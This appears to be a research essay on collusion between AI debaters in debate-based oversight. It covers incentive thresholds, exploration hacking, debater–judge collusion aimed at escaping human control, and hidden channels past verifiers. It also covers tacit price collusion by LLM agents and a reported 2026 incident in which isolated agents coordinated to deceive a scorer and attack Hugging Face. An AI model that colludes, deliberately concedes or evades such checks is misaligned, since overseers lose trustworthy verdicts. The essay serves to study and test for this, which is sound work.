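The provers get the highest total in both rows by answering correctly. Chen, McCauley and Singh call the loss from a wrong answer the utility gap. Here a false "no" lowers the provers' total by 1/2, and a false "yes" lowers it by at least 1/6.

Once the maximum payment is set, the utility gap gives a collusion threshold, the outside stake that the provers must exceed to profit from a false answer. If the maximum is 10, they need a stake above 5 to give a false "no", but a stake just above 1.67 could be enough for a false "yes". The verifier can improve on this by paying 2/3 of the maximum for "no" instead of 1/2, which makes both thresholds 3.33. She can also run the test three times and pay for "yes" only if the claim passes every time. A false "yes" then succeeds with probability at most 1/27, and its threshold rises to 4.6 if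 "no" still pays 1/2 of the maximum.

Larger payments raise the threshold in proportion, so Chen, McCauley and Singh keep the range of payments fixed when they compare protocols. Otherwise, any protocol could have a large utility gap if the verifier were rich enough.

The provers may divide the money as they like, as long as the shares do not depend on what happens during the protocol. Their total payment is larger when the answer is right, which protects the verifier.

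#### What the verifier must be able to check

The verifier needs a test that false claims usually fail, though she does not have to work out the answer herself. An ordinary debate cannot serve as this test, because a colluding opponent would let a false claim pass. The tests that Chen, McCauley and Singh use come from multi-prover interactive proofs and require a precisely specified computation, so questions that depend on human judgment are as difficult for them as for single-prover proofs.

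For questions with a precise specification, the method can solve any problem in NEXP, whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long, with two provers and three rounds of messages. It can also solve problems whose "no" answers have such proofs. In an open debate, by comparison, collusion limits the judge to NP.

A test that requires less work from the verifier can make the threshold negligible. In a second protocol, Chen, McCauley and Singh have the provers report how many cases satisfy a formula. The verifier tries a random case and pays them by the Brier rule, which rewards accurate probability forecasts. The verifier's work grows only in proportion to the length of the question.

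But suppose the provers claim that all of a million cases satisfy the formula when one does not. Their expected loss grows with the square of the error, so it is less than a trillionth of a unit of payment, and almost any outside stake would outweigh it. Chen, McCauley and Singh leave open whether a protocol for these problems can be this efficient and still have a substantial utility gap.

### Putting the burden of proof on one side

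If the debaters have evidence that they cannot forge, the principal can ask for all of it. In the earlier example of a program with two modules, the colluders proved that the first module worked and kept quiet about the second, which was broken.

Now suppose the verdict is "not safe" unless the debaters prove that both modules work. The colluders cannot prove that a broken module works, so they cannot obtain a false verdict of "safe", however large their stake. If the program is safe, they have every reason to prove it.

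Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman showed in 1981 why such scepticism draws out information. Suppose a seller can either prove a car's quality, on a scale from 1 to 10, or say nothing. The seller of a 10 proves it. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at best a 9, so the seller of a 9 does better by proving its quality too. The same reasoning applies to every lower grade except the lowest, whose seller gains nothing by speaking.

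Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a decision-maker may not need competition between interested parties if she is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and the parties' interests. In that case, collusion between the parties does her no harm. If she lacks this knowledge, competition is not generally enough, although it can make up for her ignorance when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, which they no longer are when debaters collude.

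The judge therefore has to know what proof to ask for. If the program has a third module she has never heard of, proof that the other two work will satisfy her, and the colluders can keep quiet about the third. Rival debaters would help her most in this case, because one of them would have a reason to mention the third module. A sceptical default can replace rivalry between debaters only on questions the judge already understands well.

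#### When silence has an innocent explanation

Good evidence may not exist even when a program is safe. Suppose that each module works with probability 0.9, as before, but that a working module has a conclusive test result only 90 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 programs, 810 are safe, but the debaters can prove this for only 656. The strict default rejects the other 154 safe programs along with the 190 unsafe ones.

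The judge could instead draw an inference from silence. If debaters who want a verdict of "safe" say nothing about a module, it either works but has no test result (probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09) or is broken (probability 0.1). The chance that it works is then 0.09/0.19, or about 47 per cent, compared with the 90 per cent that a judge who ignored the silence would assign.

Human judges may not be sceptical enough to do this. In laboratory experiments, Jin (2015) found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld less favourable information. Receivers were not suspicious enough of these omissions unless they got repeated feedback. A principal whose judge rarely learns whether a verdict was right should therefore write the default into the rules.

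#### When the colluders want the default verdict

Colluders who want a safe program rejected, perhaps because it competes with their own, can withhold the evidence, so their threshold is zero. A sceptical default therefore protects the principal only if she knows which outcome the debaters prefer.

She can use audits to deter collusion in the other direction. Suppose she checks 15 per cent of the "not safe" verdicts and fines the debaters 40 if the program turns out to be safe. Colluders then need a stake above 6 to make it worthwhile to suppress the evidence for a good program. With honest debaters this takes about 52 audits per 1,000 programs, roughly as many as auditing every twentieth verdict of either kind. But the audits will also catch about 23 of the 154 programs that were safe but had no proof of it, and honest debaters will be fined for those.

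### Separating the debaters

In a multi-prover proof, the provers may agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot talk to each other once the questions begin. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) uses the same setup, in which the verifier can speak to each prover privately.

In the Brier-rule protocol, the verifier asks one prover six questions and asks the other only one of the six, chosen at random. If their answers to that question differ, they lose 1. The second prover cannot adapt its answer to the other five questions, so it is in effect reading from a fixed list. If the first prover departs from that list, the verifier detects it with probability at least 1/6. The provers can never earn more than 2/11, so even this risk makes their expected payment negative.

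Cross-checking forces the provers to give consistent answers, but those answers may still be false. The verifier also has to test them against something she can check herself. In this protocol, she substitutes them into the formula.

The principal has to change the debate to use this method, because opposing debaters are supposed to disagree. She could question both debaters privately before she assigns the sides. Suppose she has 20 questions about the software and asks both debaters the same one, chosen at random. Honest debaters know the answers and always agree. A pair that wants to hide a fault has agreed on false answers to 15 of the questions. For the other five, each debater has to invent an answer, and their answers differ half the time.

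The probability that the pair is caught is therefore 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. With a fine of 40, lying costs the debaters 5 on average. The lie raises the probability of a false verdict by 0.8, so the threshold is 5/0.8 = 6.25. Three questions, each drawn independently, would raise it to about 16.5. Asking extra questions takes the principal little effort, but the threshold returns to zero if the pair has prepared for all of them, or if the debaters are copies of the same AI model and invent the same details without communicating.

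Giving the debaters different information is less promising. It can reduce the number of debates that colluders corrupt, but in the earlier example the threshold stayed at zero. It also hurts the principal when the debaters are honest, because a debater that has not seen the test results for the second module cannot object when its opponent leaves them out.

Debaters can't be completely separated during a debate, because they have to read each other's arguments to answer them. Chen, McCauley and Singh point out that if every prover sees every message, several provers are no better than one. But the principal can first question the debaters in isolation and record their answers, then let them communicate only when the debate begins.

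## Checking whether trained debaters collude

Without a court or a broker to enforce a side contract, two AI debaters would have to trust each other to keep it. Members of human cartels can often trust each other because they expect to deal with each other again, and a member who cheats would lose the others' future cooperation. Laffont and Martimort use their side-contract designer as a stand-in for these repeated dealings, which they do not model.

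### Repeated debates in place of a court

Suppose the same two debaters compete repeatedly for a prize of 10, and a coin toss assigns the sides each time. Each debater gains β from every false verdict, whichever side it has, and they make no side payments. They cooperate by having the true side concede. If either debater breaks this arrangement, both argue to win from then on. Let δ be the weight a debater puts on the next debate relative to the current one, where 0 ≤ δ < 1.

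A debater on the true side has two options.

- It can concede. It then gets β now, and in each later debate it expects 5 in prizes plus β.
- It can argue to win. Its partner is not prepared for a contest, so it wins 10 for certain but loses β. In each later debate it expects 5 in prizes plus 0.2β, since an honest debate ends in a false verdict one time in five.

Breaking the arrangement therefore costs 0.8β in every later debate. The weights on those debates add up to δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). Conceding is at least as good as arguing if

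10 ≤ β(1 + 0.8δ/(1 − δ)).

| Weight on the next debate (δ) | Smallest stake (β) that sustains collusion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.56 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.125 |

When δ is 0, the threshold is the same as for a single debate without compensation. As δ approaches 1, the stake needed approaches zero, as it would if the debaters could sign an enforceable side contract. Laffont and Martimort's designer therefore faces the equivalent of two extremely patient debaters.

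The stake needed changes little if the debater that breaks the arrangement is not certain to win. If its partner keeps its own arguments ready, so that the true side wins only 80 per cent of the time, the stake needed is 10(1 − δ). When δ is 0.9, that is 1, compared with 1.22 for a certain win.

Detection matters more, because if the partner notices a betrayal only with probability ρ, the 0.8 in the formula becomes 0.8ρ. With δ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.25, the stake needed rises from 1.22 to 3.57. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same adjustment in a model of two sellers who try to keep prices high. A debater that reads the transcript will notice a betrayal at once, but it must also remember the betrayal and recognise the culprit when they next meet. A principal can make this harder by erasing the debaters' memories or pairing them anonymously.

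The debaters must also not know which debate will be the last. If they do know and their stakes are below 10, neither will concede in the last debate, so neither has anything to lose by arguing to win in the one before it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier debate, so the arrangement fails from the start.

### What training does to δ and to shared knowledge

If developers reward each debate separately, a debater on the true side earns 0 for conceding, and training gives that concession no credit if the partner concedes in a later debate. As far as these rewards go, δ is 0. A debater with no memory of earlier debates also cannot punish its partner for a past betrayal. Rewarding debaters for their total over a series of debates raises δ, and letting them keep notes makes punishment possible.

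But the rewards do not determine the trained system's goals. A debater with an outside stake already has a goal that the rewards do not cover, and that goal may depend on verdicts reached long after the current debate. The debater's own δ could be close to 1 even if training never linked one debate to another.

In self-play, two copies of the same system debate each other. Their rewards always sum to 10, so the total does not show whether they are colluding. Training discourages concessions only because the debater on the true side earns more by arguing than by conceding, and this difference can influence training only through debates in which that debater argues.

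Let q be the probability that the true side argues. In a simple version of the usual training method, the average push towards arguing is proportional to q(1 − q). This is 0.25 when q is one half, but about 0.001 when q is one in a thousand. If q is one in ten thousand, there is only about a 10 per cent chance that the true side will argue even once in 1,000 debates. Training on single debates is therefore unlikely to turn honest debaters into colluders, but it may not correct debaters that already concede almost every time.

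Copies also share their weights, the numbers that a neural network learns during training. Both have learned the same facts, and each can predict the other's behaviour without exchanging messages. They may therefore arrive at the same arrangement without negotiating it.

The effect on the threshold depends on the copies' objectives. If each copy's objective counts only its own prize, the stake needed in a single debate is still 10, however well the copies predict each other. If each objective counts both prizes equally, conceding doesn't lower its value, because the 10 only moves from one copy to the other. Any positive stake in a false verdict is then enough, without repetition or side payments. Debaters with different model weights are less likely to share knowledge and objectives, though they may still learn to cooperate.

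### Exploration guarantees in the debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. A developer who relied on the sketch would have to defend four claims.

1. Debate training has reached an approximate equilibrium.
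2. In such an equilibrium, the system rarely makes mistakes.
3. The error rate stays low after deployment, because training continues.
4. The remaining mistakes cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Collusion threatens the first claim. In the sketch, "exploration hacking" means avoiding a highly rewarded strategy so that training will not reinforce it. A debater does this when it deliberately ignores a flaw in its partner's argument. The developer therefore needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards. In the numerical example, a true side that always concedes earns 0 but could earn 10 by arguing. A guarantee that no untried strategy would earn much more would rule out this kind of collusion without the developer having to learn the debaters' outside stakes.

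Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, who wrote the sketch, do not yet know how to obtain such a guarantee. They suggest several approaches, such as training another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, or using many samples from a trusted model to estimate how much reward is available. They expect the solution to require new methods for examining the inside of the network.

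Another suggested check is to train one debater further while the other stays fixed. Suppose a developer freezes the false side and keeps training the true side to win. If the false side's average reward falls from 10 to 2, the pair had not been playing to win before. If it stays at 10, the true side may be unable to win, or it may still be holding back. The developer could try to distinguish these two cases by training a different model for the true side.

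Any practical guarantee will also have a margin of error. If it can only rule out average losses of more than 0.05 per debate, a true side that loses 10 whenever it concedes could still concede in one debate out of 200. The sketch tolerates a small error rate because it assumes a low-stakes setting, where the research system works in an offline data centre that the developers reset regularly. The same error rate could be unacceptable if a single false verdict could do great harm.

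#### Collusion between the debaters and the judge

The debaters and an AI judge might all collude, for instance because they value escaping human control more than any reward in the game. An exploration guarantee for the debaters would not rule this out, because if the judge rules for the false side whatever anyone says, the true side has no better strategy to find. The debaters could then pass a test for that guarantee even though every verdict was false.

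A defender can reply that the developer should demand an exploration guarantee for the judge too. The judge only has to imitate human judgment in a narrow field, so it might be a much weaker model, which may be incapable of exploration hacking. But the developer would still need reliable human judgments to compare with the judge's verdicts. The exploration guarantee does not provide these, since the sketch lists good human input as a separate assumption.

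### Experiments with pricing agents

Much of the recent evidence on collusion between language models comes from simulated markets. Keppo and colleagues had AI sellers set prices simultaneously over repeated rounds, without exchanging messages. Each seller's prompt contained its costs, its previous pricing plan, up to 100 rounds of market history and a value of δ. The sellers did not know the demand function or how long the game would last. Most ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model.

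Each condition had ten runs. A run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds at the latest.

| Sellers | Average price | Increase over the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two with δ = 0 | 1.47 | about 0% |
| Two with δ = 0.95 | 1.80 | 22% |
| One with δ = 0, one with δ = 0.95 | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two with δ = 0.95, one without access to its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
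| Two with δ = 0.95, one of them a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Three with δ = 0.95 | 2.00 | 36% |
| Five with δ = 0.95 | 1.51 | 3% |

The patient pair's prices were about 6 per cent below the monopoly price. The pair's written reasoning often mentioned avoiding a price war, although Keppo and colleagues do not treat this reasoning as proof of how the models decide.

Patience and information affect collusion in the direction that the repeated-game model predicts, but less sharply. In the model, a pair cannot collude if one seller has a δ of 0, whereas the mixed pair in the experiment still charged 10 per cent more than the competitive price. A difference in model size did not prevent collusion either. The larger model led and the smaller one followed, though they took about 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. Replacing one of two debaters with a smaller model may therefore do little to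 stop them from colluding.

Smaller models can also learn to collude. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports tacit collusion by a 7-billion-parameter model over 300 rounds, even though the agents started with the belief that prices should be near the competitive level. Adding noise did not reduce collusion and may have made it worse.

*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents whose prompts had been optimised to increase profits. Agents without this optimisation colluded only in the aggregate, and their prices were unstable. The optimised agents held steadier prices, divided profits more evenly and carried the behaviour over to new markets. Optimisation had added coordination rules to their prompts, such as keeping a stable discount relative to a rival and avoiding ties. Optimising agents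 for reward can therefore produce collusion even when nobody asks for it.

However, sellers who raise prices together earn more from the market itself, while debaters in a constant-sum debate gain from colluding only if they have a stake in something outside the debate. The pricing experiments show that language models can coordinate without a side contract when doing so is profitable, but they don't show that debaters would have a reason to collude.

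### Competitive and cooperative debate

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* compares three versions of debate that give the debaters different objectives. In each, two language models check another model's answer for a mistake. In the competitive version, each debater tries to persuade the judge of its own position. In the consensus-seeking version, they try to agree. In the collaborative version, they add missing evidence and acknowledge each other's correct points.

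The following results are averages over ten repetitions of three error-detection tasks. The F2 score, here out of 100, combines the share of real errors found with the share of alarms that are correct, and gives more weight to finding errors.

| Debaters (the first model is also the judge) | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative | Better debater alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4o-mini and Llama3.1-70B | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
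| Llama3.1-70B and GPT4o-mini | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 | 81.0 |
| GPT4o-mini and Mistral-Small | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 | 81.0 |
| Llama3.1-70B and Mistral-Small | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 | 77.3 |

Collaborative debate scored 12 to 37 points higher than competitive debate. In a separate comparison, changing the judge altered collaborative debate's score by 0.03 points, compared with 22.88 for competitive debate.

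The two protocols differ in more than their objectives, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the objective. The collaborative protocol also checks quotations, asks debaters to look for weaknesses in their own claims, and skips the debate if the two models agree at the start. Competitive debate scored higher when it also skipped those cases, but still lower than collaborative debate. The experimenters set the objectives through prompts instead of training the models on different rewards.

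The paper also offers a proof that collaboration is at least as good as competition, but the proof compares the worst equilibrium of competitive debate, in which the messages contain no information, with the best equilibrium of collaborative debate. The paper acknowledges that earlier experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues found settings in which competitive debate was informative.

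The consensus-seeking debates are the more useful comparison for collusion. These debaters settled their disagreements largely without regard to which of them was right, so the judge lost evidence that an open dispute might have revealed. Yet they scored only 0.6 to 2.6 points below the collaborative debaters. None of them had an incentive to bring about a wrong verdict, and debaters that did could cause much more damage.

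Evidence from trained debaters is more limited. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which self-play debate training raised the judge's accuracy by about 4 per cent on questions about long texts. Widespread collusion against the judge would probably have lowered that accuracy. But higher average accuracy does not rule out occasional collusion, or collusion by debaters with more at stake.

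### Coordination without a contract

An incident in July 2026 shows that AI agents can coordinate on a large scale without an enforceable agreement. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through shared infrastructure and worked together to deceive the automated scorer, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

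METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, conducted its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with a researcher from Redwood Research. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, assigned each other work, and developed conventions such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with each other. Some formed teams with agents that had the same task, calling them their "exact duplicates". Coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

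Some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for what they called the "collective". Repeated interaction does not easily explain this, because an agent whose run has ended cannot receive a favour in return. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face because they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their "peers". The sacrifice was often small, since other agents recruited volunteers that had little budget left or that believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. By contrast, a debater that concedes when arguing the true side gives up an expected prize of 8.

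Most of the activity came from instances of a single model. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, estimates in a shorter post with the same title that a second model accounted for roughly 5 per cent. This fits the idea that copies may cooperate more readily, but there was no comparison group of agents with different weights. OpenAI isolates agents in most of its training and evaluation but sometimes lets them delegate work and communicate. It is unclear whether this taught them to cooperate, because METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

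The incident means that a principal should not assume debaters are isolated just because she intended them to be. But it is not evidence about debate, because the agents were not rivals for a fixed prize, and many shared the goal of finding a way to pass tasks they could not solve. METR's findings are also limited, because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts.

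### What a test would vary

A test for collusion needs questions whose answers the tester knows but the judge does not. The tester can give the debaters a reason to collude by promising each of them a bonus for every false verdict, and then vary conditions that should make collusion easier or harder.

| Condition | Settings to compare | Pattern that would suggest collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in a false verdict | Bonuses of 0, 2, 5 and 12 | More concessions by the true side as the bonus rises |
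| Repetition | Single debates; long series with and without memory | Concessions at smaller bonuses when debaters remember earlier debates |
| Weights | Copies of one model; different models | More concessions between copies |
| Communication | None; private messages before the debate | More concessions after private messages |
| Scoring | A fixed total; an extra payment for agreement | False agreement, even without a bonus for false verdicts |
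| Judge | An independent judge; a copy of the debaters | False verdicts even when the true side argues well |

In single debates without compensation, a debater that cares only about its payments should concede for a bonus of 12 but not for a bonus of 5. With memory and a δ of 0.9, a bonus of 2 should be enough. The pricing experiments suggest that the change from not conceding to conceding will be gradual.

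*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) is a possible template for comparing different models. In it, four different language models each run a firm for an unknown number of rounds. Each model sees a table of the last 20 rounds and its own notes from the previous round. A debate version could give each debater a similar record of past debates and opponents.

Offering debaters bonuses shows when they will collude, but not whether they already have a stake of their own in the verdict. To check for such a stake, the tester can set the bonus to zero and compare errors on neutral questions with errors on questions where the debaters might favor a particular verdict, such as whether to shut down a related model. The two sets of questions must be equally difficult, because otherwise a difference in errors could be due to difficulty alone.

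### What a test would measure

The most obvious measure is the share of verdicts that are false. In the example, this is 20 per cent with honest debaters. If collusion raises it to 25 per cent, the tester needs about 1,100 debates in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the pair colludes in only one debate in a hundred, the share rises to 20.8 per cent, and the tester needs about 40,000 debates in each condition. With ten runs per condition, as in the pricing experiments, the tester would detect only large effects.

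More false verdicts may also mean that the true side argued badly. To distinguish this from collusion, the tester can rerun the same debate with a replacement of similar ability that is known to be trying to win. If the replacement wins far more often, the original debater probably held back. The tester can also give the original debater the same question without a bonus to see whether it finds the argument it left out.

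Such comparisons are easier with AI agents than with human subjects, because experimenters can reset the agents and change one thing at a time. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes how Fish and colleagues took advantage of this. A tester could save two debaters partway through a series and run the next debate twice from that point. In one version the true side concedes as usual, and in the other the tester makes it argue to win. If the partner stops conceding only after the second version, it is punishing a betrayal, and such punishment sustains collusion in the repeated game.

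Checking the verdicts is not enough, because a debater can pass on hidden information while the verdict stays correct, as Holland and colleagues showed. They measure this by how much the transcript reveals about a fact unrelated to the question. A tester could secretly give one debater a random yes-or-no fact and train a separate model to guess it from the transcript. If the model is right much more than half the time, the debaters may have a channel they could use to coordinate. Holland and colleagues propose checking for persistent small biases across several rounds, which limits this kind of disclosure but gives the verifier more work.

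The debaters' private reasoning may offer clues too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the debaters think in a section that neither the other players nor the judge can see. An experimenter can search this section for plans to concede, but finding none would not prove that the debaters are honest.

Finally, the tester has to show that the test can detect collusion when it exists. A simple check is to give the debater arguing the true side the same paper's instructions for a debater that wants the wrong verdict. If the share of false verdicts does not then rise well above 20 per cent, either the test is too insensitive or the debater is not following the instructions. A harder check would use debaters that the tester has trained to collude covertly.

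Test questions must also resemble the questions the principal will later ask, because debaters that can recognise a test may collude only when they are not being tested. If a reliable test finds no deliberate concessions in 300 independent debates, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that they occur in fewer than 1 per cent of debates with similar questions, debaters and stakes.
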